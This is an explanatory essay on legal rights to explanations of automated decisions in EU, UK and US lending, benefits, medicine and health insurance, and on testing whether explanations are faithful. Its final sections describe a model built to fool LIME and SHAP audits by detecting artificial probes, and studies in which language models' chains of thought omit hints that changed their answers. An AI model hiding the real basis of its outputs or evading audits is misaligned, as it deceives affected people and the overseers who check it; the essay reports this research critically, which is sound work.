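Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that a human really makes after seeing a score. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations.

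The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, so the cases of the loan applicant and the disability claimant both fall within it. The case of the man with the shadow on his lung probably does not, because software that reads scans is normally classed as high-risk under a different annex, as a medical device.

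Article 86 requires only that the decision was taken "on the basis of" the output, not "solely" on that basis, although a recital in the Act's preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. A deployer could cite the recital and argue that the score was one consideration among several. That argument has some force because courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot narrow an article whose wording is clear.

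Having a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026). Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, can decide for themselves that a system is exempt because it only performs a preparatory task. But this exemption never applies to systems that profile people, as credit and benefit scoring both do.

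Article 86 would be more useful to the disability claimant than the GDPR. An account of the AI's role should include her score of 31, the required score of 40, and whether caseworkers usually depart from the score. The "main elements of the decision" should include how the authority applied the walking test and which evidence it accepted. Together, these details come close to the reasons administrative law would require. However, Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

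### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed much of the AI Act. Under the amended Article 113, Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the resulting duties, will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, and the Act's general starting date remains 2 August 2026, so Article 86 formally applies now.

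It is doubtful that Article 86 helps anyone, because it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is among the postponed rules. Two readings are tenable. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Annex III is not postponed and already identifies the systems. She could add that lawmakers who listed the postponed sections so precisely would have listed Article 86 if they had meant to delay it.

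Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle and has received less attention. As amended, it applies "this Regulation" to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date. Operators include deployers, so on a literal reading, a bank that uses an existing scoring system owes nobody an explanation under Article 86, even after December 2027, until the system's design changes significantly. Public authorities would have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Omnibus's preamble offers some support for a narrower reading, because it presents the grace period mainly as time for providers to meet design and certification requirements. An applicant in December 2026 can reasonably cite Article 86 but should not rely on it alone.

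Requests also face practical problems. The postponed part includes the deployer's duty to tell people that it uses a high-risk system, so a person may not know there is anything to ask about. It also includes the provider's duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret the output. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, advises them to secure that information in the purchase contract, before a complaint arrives. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that several EU countries have yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise some AI systems.

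A refused borrower may have stronger rights under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. The national rules implementing it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive covers any credit assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her point of view and request human review. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

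### The UK, US credit law and Colorado

Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result when they assess this. Organisations can generally make such decisions without fitting one of the old exceptions, unless they use sensitive data such as medical records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. People still have a right to meaningful information about the logic. UK courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet* into account but need not follow it.

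A UK bank therefore has more freedom than a German bank to refuse loans by automated decision, though it owes a broadly similar explanation. The change makes less difference to the disability claimant, whose file is mostly health data.

US credit law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or tell her that she can request them, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under Regulation B, telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender used, and suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. If the age of her car counted against her, the lender must say so, but it need not justify considering it.

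The commentary also leaves lenders some choice over which reasons count as principal. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 5 for payment history. If people who just passed average 30 for income and 28 for payment history, her weakest factor is payment history, where she is 23 points below average, compared with 20 for income. If all applicants average 50 and 35, her weakest factor is income, where she is 40 points below average, compared with 30 for payment history. Two lenders with the same scoring system could therefore lawfully give her different but accurate principal reasons.

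In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law on the use of AI in important decisions, such as those about lending, jobs and housing. The legislature postponed that law and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect. The new law, on automated decision-making technology, starts on 1 January 2027. Companies will then have to give people they turn down a plain-language explanation of the decision and the technology's part in it. People will also be able to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

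### An answer for a refused loan

Suppose a bank in the EU uses an automated system to refuse a woman a loan, and she asks for an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The first seven sentences below, if true, would probably satisfy *Dun & Bradstreet*. The eighth is optional. The middle column shows whether each sentence would read the same if the score had been wrong, meaning that she would have kept up her payments.

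| Sentence in the bank's answer | Same if the score was wrong? | Mistake it could help her find |
|---|---|---|
| 1. We refused you a loan of €10,000 because your credit score was 540 and we require 600. | Yes | None |
| 2. A computer system made this decision without any involvement by our staff. | Yes | An automated decision that the law does not permit |
| 3. It used your income (€2,400 a month), your existing loan repayments (€520 a month), two late card payments in the past year and your eight months in your present job. | Yes | Wrong or outdated information |
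| 4. It gives lower scores to people whose details resemble those of past borrowers who fell behind. | Yes | None |
| 5. Your existing repayments lowered your score most, followed by the late card payments. | Yes | A factor that the bank should not have counted |
| 6. If your repayments had been €300 a month or less, and nothing else had changed, you would have scored at least 600 and we would have made the loan. | Yes | A refusal that depended on a debt she has already cleared |
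| 7. You can correct these details, give us your views, contest the decision or ask a member of staff to review it. | Yes | None, but it tells her how to act on the others |
| 8. Of our past borrowers who scored between 520 and 560, 20 in every 100 fell three months behind. | Yes, if the system misjudged only her; no, if low scores do not predict missed payments | A scoring system that does not work |

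Sentence 1 alone would not be enough in the EU or the US. Sentences 3, 5 and 6 are the most useful because they give her something to check. If one of the late payments belongs to someone with the same name, she can have it removed and ask for a new score. But if all her details are correct and she would have repaid, the first seven sentences won't reveal that. They describe how the system reached its result, and it would have reached the same result in the same way whether or not she would have repaid.

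No explanation rule described here clearly requires sentence 8, and the bank may struggle to write it because it knows only how the people it lent to behaved. Without that sentence, a letter can be lawful and accurate yet leave out a lot. If refused applicants behave like past borrowers with the same scores, 80 of every 100 people who receive this letter would not have fallen three months behind. The bank may still have good commercial reasons to refuse them all, since a few unpaid loans can cost it more than it earns on the rest.

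## Establishing what doctors and health insurers must explain

The man with the shadow on his lung probably cannot rely on Article 86, but the much older law of informed consent requires his doctor to tell him enough about a treatment to choose or refuse it. If he lives in the United States and his insurer refuses to pay, other rules require the insurer to explain why, and its duties resemble those of a public authority.

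### Which risks a doctor must mention

For much of the twentieth century, doctors largely decided what to tell patients. English courts applied the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. Most American courts also deferred to professional custom. A patient who suffered a complication therefore had no claim if doctors did not usually mention it.

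A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this approach in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with back pain, lost the use of his legs after an operation on his spine and a fall from his hospital bed. His surgeon had not mentioned the risk of paralysis, which he later put at about 1%. The court held that the law must set the standard of disclosure, because a patient cannot really decide for himself if the medical profession controls what he knows. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding whether to have the treatment. The court thought it unrealistic to demand that doctors mention every risk, but said they should cover the hazards of the treatment, the alternatives, and what will probably happen without treatment. About half the US states now use a version of this test,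 and the others still look to what doctors customarily disclose.

In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since childhood. A surgeon operated on that eye, and she lost the sight in her left eye to an inflammation that follows about one in 14,000 such operations. She had questioned him "incessantly" about complications and asked whether something could cover her good eye during surgery, though she never asked whether the operation itself could harm it. The risk was small, but it threatened her only good eye, and the court upheld an award of more than A$800,000.

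In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court adopted both parts of the Australian test. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, believing that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which the obstetrician thought was not in their interests. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors may withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not to stop her from making a choice they disagree with. It added that a percentage alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, since that also depends on the patient's life and on what she hopes to gain.

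### Which alternatives a doctor must mention

Doctors have more control over the list of alternatives. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the death of Neil McCulloch, who had a cardiac arrest the day after leaving hospital. His cardiologist had not offered him anti-inflammatory drugs because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. His family argued that a court should decide which alternatives are reasonable, just as it decides which risks are material. The judges instead applied the *Bolam* test, which asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion supports the doctor's judgment. If a condition has ten possible treatments and a doctor, with that support, judges only four of them reasonable, she need not mention the other six. She must explain the advantages,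 disadvantages and material risks of all four.

The family's lawyers objected that a patient's choices would then depend on which doctor he saw. That is true, but the court thought the alternative worse, because doctors would have to discuss treatments they considered unsuitable, and patients might find a long list confusing. The ruling protects a doctor's clinical judgement, but it is less clear whether it protects a doctor who lets software narrow the options. If an AI system displays four of ten possible treatments and the doctor passes them on without considering the rest, the doctor has not made the judgement that the court was protecting. The doctor might still escape liability if other responsible doctors would have chosen the same four.

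### What the man with the shadow needs to know

If the doctor follows the system and recommends a biopsy, she must warn the man of its material risks, such as a collapsed lung, and tell him about reasonable alternatives. She must mention repeating the scan in three months unless she judges that unreasonable for a shadow like his and responsible specialists would support her judgment. She should also explain what the biopsy is likely to achieve, which depends on how likely he is to have cancer. She and the system disagree about that likelihood.

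The doctor should tell the patient more than the system's 80% estimate, because her disagreement with it can change the estimated chance that he has cancer. Suppose she read 100 scans with that rating by herself and saw a scar in 10 of the 80 that show cancer and in 15 of the 20 that do not. She and the system would disagree about 25 scans, and 10 of those 25 patients, or 40%, would have cancer. A 40% chance is still a strong reason to consider a biopsy, but a man with weak lungs might prefer to wait for another scan. The hospital may well not have this figure, but the doctor can at least tell the patient that she and the system read the scan differently.

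If she trusts her own reading and tells him the shadow is a scar, the dispute is mainly about diagnosis, which UK courts judge by professional practice. Under *McCulloch*, she does not have to offer a biopsy if responsible doctors would agree it is unreasonable. She may have trouble finding such doctors if specialists know the system is usually right.

### Whether the doctor must mention the AI

A patient's consent to the biopsy is valid even if the doctor never mentions the AI. In *Rogers*, the High Court of Australia explained that consent is valid once the patient knows "in broad terms" what the procedure is. Failing to disclose a risk can be negligent, but it does not make the procedure an assault. The patient's claim would therefore depend on whether a careful doctor would have mentioned the AI.

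The American law professor Glenn Cohen concluded in 2020 that doctors will generally not be liable for failing to tell patients they used AI. He reasoned that doctors already rely on journal articles, past patients and vague memories of lectures without listing them. He thought a court might decide otherwise if the patient asks, if the system is opaque or dominates the decision, or if the hospital uses it to cut costs.

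The contrary view, based on the materiality test, is that doctors should mention AI if reasonable patients care about it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI. But the test covers risks and alternatives, not everything a patient would like to know. Discomfort with AI is not a medical risk, and a system that makes diagnosis more accurate reduces the risk to the patient. The argument is much stronger where the AI changed the advice, or where nobody has tested it on patients like this one. Both the system's reading and the doctor's own doubts then bear on whether the man should have the biopsy. In any case, the doctor should answer truthfully if he asks whether a computer read his scan.

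Some legislatures have acted without waiting for the courts. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California requires a notice on clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. A patient who receives only a notice learns that AI was involved, but not whether to believe its output.

The consent cases give him no right to learn how the system works. *Montgomery* warned doctors against "bombarding the patient with technical information", and a description of a neural network would be exactly that. Doctors need not explain the mechanism of a drug either, and sometimes nobody knows it. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works. US law requires a drug's maker to prove its effectiveness in well-controlled trials,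 and if the mechanism is unknown, the label has to admit this. A patient deciding whether to take lithium needs to know how much it is likely to help, that it can damage the kidneys, and what else she could take. (Philosophers have used such drugs to defend accurate AI systems that nobody can explain.)

The argument for disclosing the system's error rate is stronger, because the error rate affects the chance that the man will have a needle put into his lung unnecessarily. *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a case about a human surgeon, offers some support. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let a patient present evidence that her surgeon had rarely performed the operation that left her disabled, and that more experienced surgeons had much better results. Many other American courts have declined to make doctors disclose their own track records, and Wisconsin has since returned to a standard based on what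 reasonable doctors disclose.

A doctor also cannot disclose an error rate that nobody has measured. In *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018), the English Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a woman who suffered lasting pain after a hysterectomy, partly because gynaecologists at the time did not know enough about that risk to have a duty to warn of it. The test includes risks that professionals *should* have known about, so a hospital that never checks its AI system could still be liable, but the patient would have to prove that a careful hospital would have checked.

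To win damages, a patient must prove that the doctor should have mentioned the AI and that the omission caused harm. Under *Canterbury*, the patient must show that the undisclosed risk materialised and that a prudent person who knew of it would probably have refused the treatment. UK courts consider what the particular patient would have done. If the man's lung collapses after a warning that it might, he has to show that he would have refused the biopsy had he known about the AI or how often it errs. If the biopsy finds cancer early, he has suffered no loss.

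### When a doctor can review the basis of the software's advice

To tell a patient how reliable a system is, the doctor needs that information herself. US law on medical devices gives some software companies a reason to supply it. Software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier, explains the four conditions a program has to meet:

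- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as the trace of a heartbeat.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing her judgement.
- It is meant to let her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

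The system that read the man's scan analyses an image, so it is a medical device no matter how well it explains its results. Other programs take a radiologist's own written findings and draft a summary, with a suggested diagnosis, for her to revise. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against such a program if only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Even when software presents a single option, the doctor must tell the patient about reasonable alternatives.

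The FDA interprets the "basis" of a recommendation broadly. It recommends that companies describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they developed it, and what data they used. They should also report validation results, including any patient groups for whom performance varies or is unknown. For each patient, the software should flag missing or unexpected data, and the FDA thinks it helps to show how the logic applied to that patient. These recommendations also cover proprietary software. They go further than most duties to give reasons because they call for evidence of how well the system performs, as well as an explanation of the individual case.

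The guidance is not binding, so companies may choose other ways to enable independent review. The FDA does not check an exempt program's validation results before the program goes on sale. The exemption depends on what the software is intended to enable, so a company does not have to prove that doctors actually catch the software's errors. Experiments give mixed evidence on whether explanations help doctors do so.

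The FDA cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and does not accept that a professional can independently review advice in an emergency. Its 2022 guidance treated urgency as part of the condition about recommendations, while the revised guidance moves it to the condition about independent review. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that this move leaves the overall approach unchanged and that the FDA still has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

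### What an insurer must say when it refuses to pay

Now suppose the doctor requests approval for the biopsy and the insurer refuses because its own system rates the procedure as unnecessary. Most private employers' health plans in the US fall under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). Section 503 of the act requires a plan that refuses a claim to give "specific reasons" in writing, in language the member can understand, and to offer a full and fair review.

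Under the regulations, the letter must cite the plan terms behind the refusal. If the plan considers the treatment medically unnecessary, the letter must also explain how the clinical judgement applies to the patient's circumstances, or offer that explanation free on request. "Our system did not find this biopsy medically necessary" would not be enough. The letter might instead explain that the shadow has not grown in two years and that the plan's guideline recommends another scan for stable shadows. The man's doctor could then reply that the earlier scan shows a different part of the lung.

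The plan has 15 days to decide on an ordinary request for approval, or 72 hours if it is urgent. On appeal, a different person must review the case afresh and consult a health professional who was not involved in the refusal. The man can see the documents relevant to his claim, and if he loses the appeal, he can usually take a dispute about medical judgement to an independent reviewer.

Several federal appeals courts have refused to let plans defend a denial in court with reasons they did not give the patient, much as *Chenery* limits federal agencies. In *D.K. v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), one of these courts also held that a plan had acted arbitrarily because its denial letters did not address the opinions of the doctors treating a suicidal teenager. But where a plan gives its administrator discretion, as many do, a court will overturn only an unreasonable decision. A patient who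 wins gets the benefit or a new decision, but normally no compensation for harm suffered while waiting.

Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits to older and disabled Americans, follow separate federal rules. Since January 2026, these plans, Medicaid programmes and many plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces have had to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorization (approval before treatment) for anything other than drugs. Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans generally have seven days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones. Insurers must also publish how often they approve and refuse requests. A high refusal rate may justify an investigation, but it does not show how many refusals were wrong.

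In 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use algorithms to help make coverage decisions, but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. An algorithm's prediction of how long a patient will need care is not enough to justify ending that care.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that a treatment is medically unnecessary. An AI tool may not refuse, delay or change care on that ground. A tool that assists with the decision must consider the patient's own medical history and may not rely solely on group data. Insurers must also periodically review the tool's performance and revise it to maximise accuracy and reliability. This is one of the few duties in this area that directly concern how often a system is right, but insurers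 owe it to the regulator and need not include the results in refusal letters. The law does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because ERISA overrides state insurance law for those plans.

### The UnitedHealth case

The best-known lawsuit over AI and health insurance is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Patients and the families of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to end cover for nursing care. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation while he still needed it, and his family paid for about a year of care until he died.

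On 13 February 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (Clough, 2025) reported that the judge had let the patients continue with claims for breach of contract, although federal law displaced several of their claims under state law. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about claims. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, and the patients can win without proving that the refusal letters were inadequate or that nH Predict was inaccurate. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide on cover.

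That question also determines what evidence the patients can obtain. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how much money the company expected to save on this kind of care, and how its internal AI Review Board supervised the program. UnitedHealth must also produce performance evaluations of the staff who recommended ending care. It can withhold the program's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines, which the magistrate judge did not consider relevant to the contract claims. Without these, the patients' experts will struggle to test the program themselves, although UnitedHealth's own analyses may show how accurate it was.

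The complaint alleges an error rate above 90%, based on how often patients win their appeals, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those patients may have unusually strong cases, so their success rate may not apply to other refusals. The court's order cites a Senate investigation that found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests a link, but it does not show that the program made the decisions or that the additional refusals were wrong.

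No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced the doctors. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the court gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September asked both sides to propose extensions. The September order also let UnitedHealth amend its defence. According to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients claim that they overpaid for their insurance, as one measure of their loss, and UnitedHealth wanted to add the argument that customers cannot sue over rates filed with a regulator.

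### How the duties compare

The table sets the duties of doctors and US insurers beside those of public authorities.

| | Public authority's reasons | Informed consent | US insurer's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The person affected and any court that reviews the decision | The patient | The patient and, in some cases, the doctor who requested the treatment |
| Content | How the facts satisfy or fail the legal test, with answers to the main disputed points | Material risks, expected benefits and reasonable alternatives, including no treatment where that is reasonable | Specific reasons; under ERISA, also the plan terms and the clinical judgement as applied to the patient |
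| Timing | With the decision, soon after it or on request, depending on the system; courts are wary of reasons that come later | Before treatment, except in an emergency | For approval before treatment, 72 hours if urgent and otherwise usually 7 or 15 days |
| Remedy | Usually a fresh decision, which may be the same | Damages, if the undisclosed risk causes harm and disclosure would have led to a different choice | Appeal, often independent review, and then a court order for the benefit or a fresh decision |
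| Is evidence of accuracy required? | Rarely, though US courts may consider the risk of error when they assess a procedure | Not as a general rule, though a known error rate may be material to the patient's choice | Not in the letter; California separately requires insurers to review the accuracy of their AI tools |

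## Checking whether an explanation describes how the system decided

The EU's Court of Justice expects a lender to explain the procedure it "actually applied", but a refused applicant cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is true. Someone with access to the system has to test the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates faithfulness (whether an explanation describes how the system decided) from plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) and utility (whether it helps them reach their goal).

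### Changing a factor and running the system again

If the authority tells the disability claimant that her lack of a hospital admission lowered her score the most, a tester can change that entry to one admission, keep everything else the same and run the system again. A rise from 31 to 45 would support the explanation, and no change would count against it. The tester should also change facts that the explanation leaves out. If changing her nationality moves the score by ten points, an explanation that omits nationality is unfaithful, even if every factor it lists affects the score.

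Changing one fact at a time can mislead. If a system refuses anyone who has a job or has not been in hospital, a claimant with a part-time job and no hospital admission will still be refused when either fact alone is changed. Neither fact seems to matter, although together they fully explain the result. Testers therefore have to try combinations, and the changed file should still describe someone who could exist, because a system's score for a 20-year-old with 30 years of prescriptions reveals little about how it decides real claims.

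### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, deal with combinations by averaging over them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In an AI explanation, the inputs take the place of the players. The method starts from a baseline, meaning a reference case for comparison, and replaces its values one by one with the claimant's. It records how far the score moves at each step and averages the results over every possible order. For a system with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is:

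φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the claimant's values and all the others have the baseline's. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. With two inputs there are two orders, and each counts for half.

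Here are the scores from a simplified benefit system with two inputs:

| | No job | Part-time job | Full-time job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission in the past year | 70 | 55 | 35 |
| No admission | 50 | 31 | 27 |

The claimant has no admission and a part-time job, so she scores 31. Take as the baseline a typical successful claimant, who has been in hospital, has no job and scores 70. The method has to divide a difference of 39 points:

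- Changing the admission first lowers the score from 70 to 50, a loss of 20. Changing the job then lowers it to 31, a loss of 19.
- Changing the job first lowers the score from 70 to 55, a loss of 15. Changing the admission then lowers it to 31, a loss of 24.

The average for the admission is −22 and the average for the job is −17, which add up to −39. The missing admission looks like the main reason for the low score.

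If the baseline is instead a working adult with a full-time job and no admission, who scores 27, the admission factor gets a value of zero because the claimant has no admission either. Her part-time job gets +4. The system and her score have not changed, but the job now counts in her favour and the admission factor does not count at all. Software often averages over a group of baseline cases. A group split evenly between the two baseline cases here would give −11 for the admission factor and −6.5 for the job.

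All of these figures are correct, but they depend on whom she is compared with. The values −22 and −17 explain why she scored lower than a successful claimant, while 0 and +4 explain why she scored higher than a full-time worker. None of them shows how an admission would have changed her own score, which would have risen 24 points, from 31 to 55. The US lenders who can choose which group to compare an applicant with can likewise change the main reason without changing the decision.

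A letter that gives the values without the baseline is therefore close to meaningless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of these methods to unstated choices like this one. Even with the baseline, many claimants would struggle to understand the values. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites the objection that interpreting algorithmic explanations takes statistical and specialist knowledge that most laypeople lack.

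### How explanation methods disagree, and how to deceive them

Attribution methods, which assign each input a share of the result, often disagree about the same case. *Feature salience* (2026) cites work going back to 2021 on these disagreements and on how the results change with a method's settings. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared several methods, partly on artificial data, and found that none was best in all conditions. It warns against choosing a method by its reputation, because the explanation may sound plausible but be inaccurate. An organisation facing a complaint could also run several methods and send the applicant only the explanation that reflects best on it.

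A developer can also design a system to make its explanations misleading. LIME and SHAP feed the system artificial variations of a case, which often look different from real records. In 2020, Slack and colleagues used this difference to build a system that decided real cases by race but switched to a harmless factor whenever a case looked artificial. The explanations then tended to name the harmless factor. A regulator who compared the system's decisions about real people would be more likely to notice the discrimination.

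*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) concludes that post-hoc explanations cannot support a genuine challenge, because a person who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation disputes an approximation of the system. This is a fair description of LIME, but a tester can check an approximation by changing the factor named in the explanation and running the real system again. The applicant's main difficulty is that she usually has no access to the system to run this test.

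### Whether a faithful explanation can show that the decision was wrong

Even a faithful explanation may not help an applicant prove a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish between changing one's circumstances to get a better result and showing that the original result was an error. They argue that popular explanation methods are little use for showing an error. They examine counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, a method that looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the system's result the same in nearly all similar cases.

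An explanation only describes what the system does. To use it to challenge the decision, the applicant also needs a belief about how such decisions should be made. For example, a bank refuses a woman who earns €2,400 a month and tells her that it would have accepted €2,410. She replies that two people so alike should get the same answer. If she is right, one of the two answers is wrong, but it could be the approval at €2,410.

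LIME might show that a higher income *lowers* the system's estimate that someone like the applicant will repay. If that makes no sense, the estimate is wrong for someone similar to her, though the error may be too small to affect any decision. An Anchors explanation that conflicts with a sound reason for approval shows that the system decides some similar cases wrongly, but hers need not be among them. Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of these claims mathematically. Each conflict establishes an error "somewhere" among cases like hers. Most systems make errors somewhere, so the bank can admit this and still refuse her.

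They propose three kinds of better evidence, including errors in the data and relevant evidence that the system did not use. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant after recording another person's late payments as hers. If the bank's own system approves her once she corrects the record, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its system. Evidence that the system did not use could be the dated drafts of a student whose work a school's software flags for cheating.

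The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure on the same data, all about equally accurate, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve. Then 30 of the models are wrong about her if her data warrant a refusal, and 70 are wrong if her data warrant an approval. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, and the bank's model is in effect a random pick unless the bank has a good reason to think it is better than the others.

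The central argument is sound, but the proposed evidence has weaknesses. The refusal could be correct even with a 30% minimum. If all 100 models refuse the applicant, the minimum falls to zero, even though bad training data may have made them all wrong. To check the effect of incorrect data, she needs to try corrected values in the system, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation in which she chooses the change. The proofs also don't cover Shapley values. The paper only argues briefly that one variant of them depends too much on cases unlike the applicant's.

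The more important limit for a lawyer is what counts as a wrong decision. Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims, so on their view a bank errs when it refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it. They deliberately set aside objections such as discrimination. But a court can quash a decision because its basis was improper or irrelevant, without deciding whether the outcome was correct. If a faithful explanation showed that nationality lowered the claimant's score, it would be strong evidence that the refusal was unlawful, even though it would be weak evidence that she cannot walk 50 metres, as her claim requires.

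Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, a national court may accept a counterfactual as a sufficient explanation. If the German argument is right, a company can then satisfy the applicant's right to an explanation without giving her what she needs to prove an error. Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR already gives people a right to try other inputs and to learn how much their results would vary between equally good models, though the judgment did not go that far.

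### What a chain of thought leaves out

A language model's input may be a whole case file, so a tester cannot easily change every fact in turn. Researchers instead plant a hint in the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports tests of this kind. In one, models were given a few worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A), and then chose (A) more often on new questions. In another, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern or the suggestion, and gave other grounds for the wrong answer.

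Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

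Later models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download on 498 questions, using the same six types of hint. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a newer DeepSeek model had the highest. The type of hint that models acknowledged least had an overall rate of 35.5%. These figures depend on how researchers classify the responses, since three automated methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

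Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. This gap matters because officials may never see the full chain. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users a summary instead. They also found that reasoning traces make readers more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

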